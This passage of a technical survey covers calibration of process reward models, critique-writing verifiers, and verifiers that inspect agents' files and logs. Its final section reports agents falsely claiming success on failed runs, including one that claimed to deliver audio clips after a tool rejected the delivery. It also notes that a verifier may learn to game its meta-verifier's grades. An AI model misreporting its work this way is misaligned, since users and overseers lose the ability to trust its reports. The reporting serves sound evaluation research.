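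ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |average score in b − average outcome in b|

ECE is easy to interpret. A value of 0.10 means that a bin's average score differs from its success rate by about 10 percentage points on average. But a model can have a perfect ECE without distinguishing good prefixes from bad ones. Suppose half of all prefixes succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A model that gives every prefix 0.5 puts all its predictions in one bin, where the average score and the success rate are both 0.5, so its ECE is 0. A model that gives the good prefixes 0.8 and the bad ones 0.2 has an ECE of 0.10, although it is far more useful because it separates the two groups.

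The Brier score ranks these two models correctly. Measured against the success rates, it is 0.16 for the constant model and 0.01 for the other one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) evaluates reward probabilities with the Brier score and log loss because both are better for predictions that are informative as well as calibrated. However, the Brier score usually can't reach zero when outcomes are single successes and failures. Even a perfectly correct prediction of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, so Brier scores from different sets of problems are hard to compare.

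The positive Brier score counts only overestimates. Average calibration error (ACE) gives every bin the same weight, which exposes large errors in bins with few predictions.

### How far off the scores are

Park and colleagues measured calibration against success probability. They took 500 problems from the MATH training set and had a generator write eight solutions to each. The same generator produced eight rollouts from each prefix of each solution, and the success rate of those rollouts was the target for that prefix. They repeated this for six generators. They tested on MATH500 and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a much harder high-school competition that was absent from the calibration data.

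The table gives the ECE of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after correction. DeepSeek trained the two small R1 models on its R1 model's output.

| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
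| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the uncorrected scores were wrong by about 51 percentage points. Nearly all of the error was overestimation, since the positive Brier score was 0.402 and the Brier score was 0.414.

Some of the corrected figures look excellent largely because the problems are so hard. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of AIME problems in one attempt, so a model that always predicted zero would also have a tiny ECE. ACE, however, stayed high for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, falling only from 0.458 to 0.399, which means the few prefixes with high predicted chances of success were still far off. The improvement is more convincing for R1-Qwen-7B, whose ACE fell from 0.368 to 0.126 and whose Brier score fell from 0.414 to 0.069.

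Part of what Park and colleagues call overconfidence may also arise because a step label can mean either that the step is valid or that the generator is likely to reach a correct answer from it. The Qwen team used a judge model as well as rollouts to label this PRM's training data, so a correct first step on an AIME problem should get a high score for validity even if the generator will probably fail later. The PRM could therefore be scoring validity well, as it was trained to do, but its scores are still no safer to use as success probabilities.

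### Quantile regression, and why a temperature was not enough

The standard way to correct overconfident probabilities is temperature scaling. It divides the model's two logits by a constant T, which the developer chooses using calibration data. For example, logits of 2 and −1 give a score of 0.95. With T = 3, the score drops to 0.73.

Every prefix with that pair of logits gets the same correction, whether the problem is easy or from AIME. Temperature scaling also can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so no T can turn a 0.95 into a 0.10. Park and colleagues also tried two more flexible corrections. Isotonic regression fits any non-decreasing curve from old scores to new ones, and histogram binning replaces each score with the average success rate in its bin. Both still use only the score. All three methods helped when a generator was so weak that nearly every score was too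 high, but they typically failed on AIME, because the right correction for a 0.95 on MATH problems is much too small there.

Park and colleagues instead finetuned the PRM so that the correction could depend on the problem and on how far the solution had progressed. They changed only a small number of parameters, and the original score remains available for ranking.

They also changed what the model predicts. An ordinary loss teaches a model to predict something like the average success probability of similar prefixes, which is too high for many of them. Quantile regression can target a lower value. For a chosen quantile β, an observed success rate p and a prediction r, the loss is

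β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high adds 0.18 to the loss, and one that is 0.2 too low adds 0.02. Training therefore pushes the prediction down until only about one in ten success rates lies below it. The finetuned PRM predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The calibration figures above use the 50% quantile, and decisions about how many samples to draw use the conservative 10% quantile.

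### How many samples to draw

If each sample is correct with probability p, and samples are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To have at least one correct sample with probability C, a system needs

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For C = 0.99 and p = 0.3, this is 4.61/0.357, or 12.9, so the system needs 13 samples. If the PRM's score is 0.8 when the true p is 0.3, the formula gives 2.9 and the system draws only 3. At least one of those three is correct with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, instead of the intended 99%. The opposite mistake only wastes samples, which is a good reason to use a low quantile.

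The rule assumes that the verifier always identifies a correct solution when there is one. Real PRMs don't, so drawing more samples can make results worse, as Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond about 400 candidates. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses a scorer whose accuracy rises with the score's rank up to some point, then falls. With such a scorer, the value of best-of-N has a single peak, so once one more sample stops helping, no later sample helps either.

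Park and colleagues tested the rule with C = 0.99 and a maximum of 64 samples per problem. The PRM estimated p before the generator had written anything, and the original PRM scores then picked the answer. The results on MATH500 were:

| Generator | One attempt | Always 64 samples | Adaptive | Share of samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% |
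| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 34% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% |

The adaptive scheme saved between 36% and 77% of the samples but lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious a wrong answer is. Accuracy kept rising with the number of samples, so there was no obvious point at which to stop sampling.

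Without calibration, the scheme drew about one sample per problem for all six generators, and accuracy was the same as for a single attempt. Under the formula, one sample is enough only if p is at least 0.99, so the uncorrected PRM must have given nearly every MATH500 problem a score that high before any solution steps were written. Such a score is defensible as a judgement of validity, because an empty solution contains no mistakes, but it is far too high as a forecast for a model that gets 23% of the problems right.

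On AIME, the calibrated scheme used 91% to 100% of the 64-sample maximum, because any estimate of p below about 7% calls for more than 64 samples. R1-Qwen-7B scored 18.0% with the calibrated scheme and 26.7% with all 64 samples, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.9% and 11.7%. These differences are probably mostly noise, since the budgets were nearly equal and the 64-sample accuracies look like single runs on 60 problems, where each problem is worth 1.7 points.

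A version for beam search recalculates the budget as solutions grow. On MATH500, the variant that adjusts how many next steps the generator proposes used between 37% and 99% of the fixed budget. Four of the six generators became more accurate, and the other two lost 0.4 and 1.2 points. Park and colleagues could run each experiment only once, so the accuracy gains are less certain than the budget savings.

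They also prove a guarantee for the best-of-N version. If only one success probability in ten lies below the predicted quantile, the chance of a correct answer is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. The proof requires a perfect selector, no cap on the number of samples, and new problems that are statistically interchangeable with the calibration problems. Moving from MATH to AIME breaks the last condition.

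### Calibrated for which generator?

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts. Let r be the score for a prefix, q₁ the success probability of the generator that produced the training labels, and q₂ the success probability of the generator now in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

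The first part is the PRM's own error, which comes from limited data and imperfect training and grows on unfamiliar problems. The second part is the difference between the two generators' success rates. If the score is 0.85, and the labelling generator succeeds 75% of the time and the current one 30% of the time, then the total error is 0.55, of which 0.10 is the PRM's own error and 0.45 is the difference between the generators. Better training on the same labels could remove only the 0.10.

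Qiao and colleagues examined the two parts of the error separately, using problems with images. When the same policy supplied the training and test labels, errors on familiar problems centred on zero, but errors on a geometry dataset held out of training were much larger. When they instead measured success with a weak 2-billion-parameter generator, the scores were systematically too high even on familiar problems. The overestimation was worse on MathVision, a harder benchmark, but both parts of the error contribute there.

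Several other papers describe the same dependence. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats it as noise in the rollout labels. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) trains a model's confidence on the success rate of one frozen answering model, and states that the result is calibrated to that model. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) proves that, over a sequence of steps, the value function of the acting policy is the predictor of eventual success with the lowest Brier score. A value function gives the expected reward from a situation under a particular policy, so it is undefined unless that policy is specified.

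A PRM can be calibrated as a predictor of success only relative to a generator and a distribution of tasks. On MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B solves 22.6% of the problems in one attempt and Qwen2.5-7B solves 79.9%. A PRM that isn't given the generator's identity must give both the same scores before either has written anything, so its average score will be wrong by about 29 percentage points or more for at least one of them. Sampling settings also change how often a generator succeeds. Park and colleagues ran all six generators at a temperature of 0.7.

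Unlike a generator's chance of finishing the problem, a step's validity doesn't depend on which generator continues from it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that 100 labels were enough to reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) of a step-checking model on ProcessBench from 0.073 to 0.011. The 0.011 was measured on ProcessBench solutions and may not hold for a new generator that makes different kinds of mistakes. A validity score also doesn't measure whether a generator will finish the problem.

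### Predicting a distribution instead of a single score

A PRM score of 0.7 can reflect good evidence for a 70% success probability, or evidence too weak to distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.9. Three methods from 2026 are designed to represent this difference.

BetaPRM, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, introduced, predicts two numbers: a mean μ and a concentration κ. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves over the values from 0 to 1, with standard deviation

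σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

For μ = 0.7 and κ = 4, σ is √(0.21/5), or 0.20. For κ = 40, it is √(0.21/41), or 0.07. The first prediction is consistent with success probabilities from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and the second with roughly 0.63 to 0.77. An ordinary PRM would output 0.7 in both cases.

The training labels are counts, such as 11 successes in 16 rollouts. An ordinary PRM learns to output 11/16, although another 16 rollouts from the same prefix might give 9 or 13 successes. BetaPRM instead predicts a distribution, and its loss is low when that distribution makes the observed count likely. A wide distribution keeps the loss moderate over many counts, while a narrow one lowers it if centred in the right place and raises it sharply if not. A second loss term penalises high concentration when the mean does not match the count.

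Li and colleagues used σ to decide when to stop sampling. Their system gives each candidate solution a range, which is wider when the steps have larger σ. It stops if the bottom of the best candidate's range is above the top of every other candidate's. Otherwise it samples new continuations of the strongest rival, starting just before its first step with a low cautious score or, if there is none, just before its most uncertain step. Compared with always generating 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens across two PRMs and four benchmarks and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Replacing the learned σ with √(μ(1 − μ)), which depends only on the score, lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons, so the concentration evidently provides some information that the score lacks.

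The mean of BetaPRM's predicted distribution can still be poorly calibrated. When Qiao and colleagues tested BetaPRM on four benchmarks with a newer generator, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.286, compared with 0.257 for a standard PRM trained on the same data. It was still slightly better at choosing among 16 solutions, with 55.7% accuracy against 55.0%. BetaPRM has no step that corrects for a change of generator, so it can predict a narrow distribution around the old generator's success probability even when the new generator's is different.

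*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of quantile regression. Because quantile regression learns each quantile separately, the predicted 90% quantile can fall below the 80% one, and a developer who wants a new quantile has to retrain. The paper instead uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. For distributions over a single number, the optimal map preserves order, so the lowest value goes to the lowest and the median to the median. Ma and colleagues learn such a map from PRM scores to observed success rates, and let it vary with the PRM's internal state at each prefix. The network's structure ensures that the map never decreases, so quantiles can't cross, and one model supplies all of them.

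Using the whole distribution of p, instead of only its average, also gives a better estimate of how many samples to draw. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Putting the average, 0.5, into the sample-size rule with C = 0.99 gives 7 samples. But if p is 0.1, all seven fail 48% of the time, so the overall chance of at least one correct sample is only 76%. Averaging the chance of success over both values of p gives 38 samples to reach 99%.

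With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on AIME, transport reduced the Brier score by an average of 66% across the six generators, compared with 47% for Ma and colleagues' version of quantile regression. That version trains a single layer on top of a frozen PRM and does much worse than the finetuned version that Park and colleagues reported. For R1-Qwen-7B, Ma and colleagues give an ECE of 0.770 before correction, 0.423 with transport and 0.433 with quantile regression, whereas Park and colleagues' quantile regression reduced it from 0.508 to 0.069. Since even the uncorrected figures differ, these results don't show that transport is better than finetuned quantile regression.

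Transport can also make estimates worse. On AIME, it worsened the *Math-Shepherd* PRM's Brier score by 52% on average, and for R1-Qwen-7B it raised the ECE from 0.220 to 0.550. Ma and colleagues explain that calibration can't recover good estimates from a PRM whose ranking is unreliable, and that their method is sensitive to differences between training and test problems.

BayesianPRM, from Qiao and colleagues, has 20 small scoring networks on top of one language model. Each includes a fixed random component so that they don't all learn the same function. Another network weights the 20 scores for each prefix, and is trained on held-out data to give more weight to the scorers that best explain the observed counts. A final adjustment multiplies each weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that scorer's score, which shifts weight towards low scores. If two scorers with equal weight give 0.9 and 0.7,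 the adjustment makes the second's weight about 55 times the first's and lowers the combined score from 0.80 to 0.70.

The final step is meant to account for the difference between generators, but it uses no information about the new generator. It lowers the score only when the scorers disagree. If all 20 scorers give 0.9 because the old generator nearly always succeeded from such prefixes, the result is still 0.9, however weak the new generator is. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the right strength for the adjustment varies with the dataset and generator, and that the adjustment can only correct overestimates. It still helped on all four benchmarks, where average ECE fell from 0.257 for a standard PRM to 0.186.

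| Method | What it predicts | Data it needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression (Park and colleagues) | Three quantiles | Rollouts from the generator in use, on 500 problems | ECE on AIME from 0.508 to 0.069 for R1-Qwen-7B |
| BetaPRM (Li and colleagues) | A mean and a concentration | Success counts for the PRM's training data | Up to 34% fewer tokens with slightly higher accuracy; ECE no better than a standard PRM's |
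| Optimal transport (Ma and colleagues) | Every quantile | The same kind of rollouts, plus the PRM's internal states | Brier score on AIME 66% lower with one PRM, 52% higher with another |
| BayesianPRM (Qiao and colleagues) | A weighted average of 20 scores | Success counts, with a fifth of the data held out | Average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186 |

The most informative comparison may be in an appendix, where Qiao and colleagues relabelled the held-out fifth of the data with rollouts from the generator they were going to test. BayesianPRM's average ECE then fell from 0.186 to 0.126. With the same relabelled data, quantile regression reached 0.187 and temperature scaling 0.290. The new labels hardly affected ranking, with best-of-16 accuracy going from 56.5% to 56.8%.

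Generating fresh labels takes a lot of computation, though. Park and colleagues use 500 problems, eight solutions per problem and eight continuations per prefix, which comes to about 640,000 continuations if solutions have 20 steps. A developer who switches to a new generator has to produce new continuations or use scores calibrated for the old one.

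## Language models that reason before they judge

Most of the ORMs and PRMs described so far read a solution and immediately output a number. Since 2024, many developers have instead built verifiers that write a critique before giving a verdict. The model can redo a calculation or reread the problem as it writes, and people can check the critique as well as the score. Writing a critique takes far more computation than outputting only a number.

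### The probability of a "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, finetuned language models to write a critique of a solution and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as its next word. Critiques of the same solution can disagree, so the verifier writes K of them, usually 32, and averages:

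score = (1/K) Σₖ p("Yes" | problem, solution, critique k)

If three critiques find a mistake and each leads to a probability of 0.02, while a fourth misses it and leads to 0.96, the score is 0.26.

One GSM8K example shows why writing a critique before scoring helps. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both, but the solution gives the price of the pair as $8 instead of $16. An ordinary ORM scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the correct price in its critique, identified the error and scored the solution 0.0015.

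Zhang and colleagues generated the GSM8K training critiques with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and kept only those whose verdict matched the known answer. This is a weak filter, because a model that guesses gets half the verdicts right. They therefore also gave Gemini a correct solution while it wrote the critiques, which made real errors easier to point out. The verifier was not given the correct solution.

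On GSM8K, best-of-N with this verifier raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH500, a verifier trained only on grade-school problems raised it from 28% to 44.6% and matched an ORM's best-of-32 accuracy with 6.4 times fewer solutions. A version that answered yes or no without a critique was about as good as an ORM or slightly better, so most of the gain came from writing critiques. Needing fewer solutions doesn't reduce total compute, though, because with 32 critiques for each of 32 solutions, the verifier writes 1,024 critiques per problem.

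### Critiques of individual steps

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, applied the same idea to the steps of a solution. They first tried prompting reasoning models to check each step, but this worked badly. Changing a few words in the prompt could move F1 on ProcessBench by 3 to 4 points. Many outputs contained no usable verdict, because the model solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution, or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

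Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of this with very little training data. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write critiques of solutions from PRM800K, and kept 1,000 that had the right format, were not too long and agreed with the human label on every step. These critiques cover about 8,000 step labels. They then finetuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the critiques to produce ThinkPRM, which scored higher on ProcessBench than the same base model trained on 712,000 labels to output scores. Although its training data was all maths, ThinkPRM also beat score-only PRMs by 8% on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 4.5% on programming problems.

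Part of what the models learned was probably to finish and state a verdict. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained over 70 F1 points, and training on 1,000 examples is unlikely to have improved its mathematics that much. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques they kept may contain bad reasoning despite having the right labels.

*GenPRM* (2025) adds program execution, so the verifier can test a step with code as well as reason about it. Fan and colleagues report average ProcessBench scores of 77.6 for a 32-billion-parameter GenPRM and 59.1 for the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM. Even a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they prompted without training it as a verifier, scores higher than ThinkPRM.

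### Using the probabilities behind a printed score

When a judge prints a score of 7 out of 10, the underlying model has also given some probability to 6, 8 and the other scores. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use these probabilities instead of the printed number. Suppose a model assigns the following probabilities to the possible scores for two candidates:

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Printed score | Expectation |
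|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 7 | 7.40 |
| Candidate B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 7 | 6.45 |

A judge that outputs its most probable score scores this as a tie. The expected score, which is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability, is almost a point higher for A.

The full method uses a 20-point scale, repeats the judgement (eight times in the main experiments) and averages over three criteria. For coding agents, these are whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs show no signs of failure. Kwok and colleagues measured how often a correct run from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, scored higher than a failed run on the same task. Extending the scale raised this rate from 73.1% to 77.5%, and going from 1 repeat to 16 raised it from 74.7% to about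 77.5%. Repetition reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Each criterion alone reached between 75.2% and 76.4%, and all three together reached 78.3%.

Removing ties can also produce wrong rankings. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. One run compared the old and new results on the real database, while the other never did and failed. Over 100 evaluations, a judge with a 5-point scale scored the correct run higher 12 times and tied the two runs 88 times. Using the expected score on the same scale removed all the ties, but the failed run won 31 times. With the 20-point scale, the failed run won 23 times and the correct run won 77. That is an improvement over breaking the original judge's ties with a coin, which would have given the correct run about 56 wins. But if a system is allowed to abstain,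 some ties might be better than 23 wrong rankings.

To compare two candidates, the method rescales their expectations to between 0 and 1, takes the difference d, and computes the preference 1/(1 + e^(−d)). For A and B, d is about 0.11 and the preference for A is 53%. Even a candidate with the best possible score gets only 73% against one with the worst, so these preferences aren't calibrated probabilities of being better. The formula probably helps explain why most of the scores Sun and colleagues collected with this method were so close to 0.5.

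The method requires no training and improved selection on several benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified, in the table below, tests whether agents can fix real software issues.

| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Average candidate | Chosen candidate | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 from one model | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 1 from each of 3 models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

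The verifier captured 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-Bench. Always using the best of the three models on SWE-Bench would have given 76.8%, so running and comparing all three added 1.4 points. Accuracy on medical-records tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.3%. The clearest gain was on pairs of robot videos, where the method picked the video showing more progress 87.4% of the time, versus 70.8% for a judge that printed its scores.

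Kwok and colleagues also propose using the score to track progress during a run. The score's rank correlation with the order of the steps was 0.848 in successful runs and 0.769 in failed ones, so a rising score is weak evidence that a run will succeed. The verifier is given only the record of a run. Sun and colleagues report that an agent able to inspect the resulting files did better with the same underlying model, succeeding on 30 of 36 tasks compared with 24.

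### Checking whether the reported faults are real

DeepSeek had decided against PRMs as a training reward for R1, but later in 2025 it trained a proof-writing model against a verifier that writes critiques. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a reference. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore had experts score model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then predict the expert's score s. If it predicted s′, its reward was

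1 − |s′ − s|

This reward does not depend on the list of faults. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that predicts 0 earns the full reward even if it misses this error and instead wrongly reports that the base case is missing. Because the generator revises its proofs in response to the listed faults, it could then change sound steps and leave the real mistake in place.

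Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults the verifier reports exist and justify its score. They trained it on critiques from the verifier that experts had graded. They then multiplied the verifier's score reward by the meta-verifier's grade to get its new reward, provided that the output had the right format. The average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. Because the meta-verifier's grades were used for both training and evaluation, some of the rise may only mean that the verifier learned to write critiques that get higher grades without being better.

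Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so DeepSeek could also label new proofs automatically. The verifier writes several critiques of a proof, and the meta-verifier assesses each reported fault several times. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Low labels rest on specific faults that repeated checks confirmed, but a label of 1 means only that the search found no confirmed fault, so any kind of mistake the model always overlooks would enter the training data as correct.

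For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each and revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds were complete. In expert grading, the system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the system usually identified real faults in its own work.

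### Four designs compared across 14 subjects

Results on maths had suggested that PRMs beat ORMs and that verifiers with critiques beat those without. A PRM that writes critiques should then be the best design of all. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested this by building four verifiers on the same base models:

| Design | What it does |
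|---|---|
| Scoring ORM | Gives the whole solution one score |
| Scoring PRM | Scores each step; the lowest score counts |
| Generative ORM | Writes a critique, then says whether the answer is correct |
| Generative PRM | Writes a critique with a verdict on each step, stops at the first wrong one, and accepts the solution only if it finds none |

For both generative designs, the final score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over several critiques.

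Maths results with PRM800K training data were largely as expected. The scoring PRM beat the scoring ORM, and both generative designs did better than either, with the generative ORM slightly ahead of the generative PRM. Lee and colleagues then turned to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas, including law, health, history and engineering. They trained on about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions and tested on 2,063 other questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had labelled the steps.

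The generative ORM did best overall, and this held for solutions from several generators. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* gives these accuracies for choosing among 16 solutions from two of them:

| Selection method | One generator | Another generator |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 50.3% | 52.4% |
| Majority vote | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Scoring ORM | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Scoring PRM | 64.9% | 61.3% |
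| Generative ORM | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| Generative PRM | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| Perfect selection | 85.9% | 73.2% |

PRMs don't always perform best, even when they write critiques. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is a little harsh because it beats both scoring designs in the last column. The evidence for the generative ORM's lead is stronger.

Their main explanation is that judging step by step goes wrong more often on long solutions. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of valid steps, independently of one another, it rejects 14% of valid five-step solutions and 46% of valid twenty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays bounded. However, this conclusion is largely built into the assumptions, which are that every step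 adds some error that the other steps don't cancel and that an ORM's error doesn't depend on length.

The experiments support this explanation better for the generative PRM than for the scoring PRM. Both PRMs did worse relative to the ORMs on longer solutions when the task was to accept or reject each solution at a threshold of 0.5. For best-of-N, Lee and colleagues compared each subject's average solution length with the verifier's gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM but only −0.06 for the scoring PRM. Using the scoring PRM's last score instead of its lowest, which keeps errors from accumulating over the steps, gave slightly worse results (64.2% and 60.4%). Length may matter less for best-of-N because the candidates all answer the same question and are often similarly long.

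Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are another part of the explanation. They made up 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench, and both PRMs did particularly badly on them. But a PRM that rejects such a solution may have correctly found the wrong step, and it loses marks only because the test scores verdicts against the final answer. Multiple-choice questions also make it easier to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The comparison therefore shows which design best predicts correct answers, and a different one might be best at finding unsound arguments. The ORMs didn't rely only on the final answer, though, because they did much worse when Lee and colleagues replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions.

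Noisy step labels are a plausible reason why the scoring PRM lost the lead it had on maths. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped labels in PRM800K, the scoring PRM's performance fell sharply. The generative PRM was less affected, so its poor results need a different explanation.

The most convincing explanation for the generative ORM's lead over the generative PRM is the filtering of the PRM's training data. A critique entered the generative PRM's training set only if it matched the step labels up to and including the first error, and critiques of long solutions seldom did. The training solutions were therefore much shorter than the test solutions, and the generative PRM gained least in the subjects where this mismatch was largest (a correlation of −0.63). The filter also left it with 94,156 critiques, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM. On maths, where the two training sets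 were about the same size, the generative ORM's lead was small. Training both designs on sets matched for size and solution length would show how much of the lead remains.

Fan and colleagues' results also suggest that checking steps isn't itself the problem. Their verifier, TIPS, also labels every step but is trained without filtering by step labels. It beat both GenPRM and ThinkPRM on ProcessBench, although it started from a newer base model.

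Lee and colleagues recommend a scoring PRM when solutions are short, step labels are clean and answers must come quickly, and a generative ORM when solutions are long or come from many subjects. They ran the multi-subject experiments only once and tested only tasks with checkable answers.

### What a critique is evidence of

A critique that rejects a solution usually makes a claim that someone can check. In another GSM8K example from Zhang and colleagues, a solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and concludes that editing took 12% of the time. The critique converts the minutes to hours and gets 1.5/7.5, or 20%. A reader can confirm this without trusting the verifier. With only a score of 0.25, they would have to find the mistake themselves.

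Critiques that accept a solution give much weaker evidence, since they mainly show that the model found no error. In one critique of a geometry solution, ThinkPRM approves every step, then raises a new doubt about whether a cut changes the surface area and dismisses it with "in this case, it seems to hold up". The solution is correct, but that remark gives no reason to believe it is. More critiques from the same model help only if they don't all miss the same error, and a model may be especially likely to miss the kinds of errors it makes itself.

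A critique can also be wrong even when the verdict is right. Several projects train judges to avoid this. *R-Align* (2026) rewards a judge only if its verdict is correct and a second model approves its critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) makes the reward depend on how well the judge's reasons match the reasons people gave. *Judging the Justification* (2026) compares critiques that reach the same correct verdict and trains the judge to prefer the better-supported one, without needing reference explanations.

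A model may not base its verdict on its critique, even when the critique is sound. It could have formed a view of the solution while reading it and then written a critique to match. DeepSeek's experiment offers some evidence that verdicts don't always depend on the stated reasons. The faults its verifier listed became more accurate but its scores did not, as they should have if they had depended heavily on those faults. A developer who wants to rely on a critique therefore has to check the faults it names, because accurate verdicts don't establish that the stated reasons are true.

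## Verifiers that inspect files, logs and running systems

A critique can expose a wrong calculation in the text of a solution, but most of an agent's work is outside the text it writes, in places such as a spreadsheet, a database or a running server. A judge that reads only the agent's final message can't check this work, and the message is poor evidence that the work is correct. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed agent runs. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it said it had verified every requirement. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents controlled robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%.

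An agent can report success in good faith and still be wrong. *Incident-Arena* (2026) has agents repair faults in running systems. In one stress test, an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a test write that succeeded before the fault came back. A judge reading the log would have found a real, successful test, but checks on the running system failed all 11 runs.

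### What logs and final states leave out

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the same models judged recorded agent runs when the judges had tools for searching the web, querying databases and operating desktop software, and when they did not. With tools, F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 (out of 100) for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model can make up for much of the disadvantage of not having them.

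A complete log of tool calls and their results also contains far more information than a final message. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that reads the whole log with Gandalf, a verifier that runs inside the agent's environment after the agent finishes. Gandalf opens the delivered files and runs code on a temporary copy, so it can't change what it grades. On personal-assistant tasks, Gandalf had an F1 of 0.955 and cost $7.68 for 24 tasks, while the log reader had an F1 of 0.934 and cost $1.43.

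On investment-banking tasks, the log reader did well when a tool call recorded the fact being checked. It misjudged 5.9% of the criteria about specific figures, compared with 4.8% for Gandalf. On accounting logic, such as whether signs and balances in the finished spreadsheet are right, the error rates were 16.2% for the log reader and 10.9% for Gandalf.

A verifier that checks only the final state has the opposite weakness. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which a tool rejected the agent's attempt to deliver audio clips without permission. One agent admitted the error, and the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both runs got full reward because the verifier checked the final state and ignored the log.

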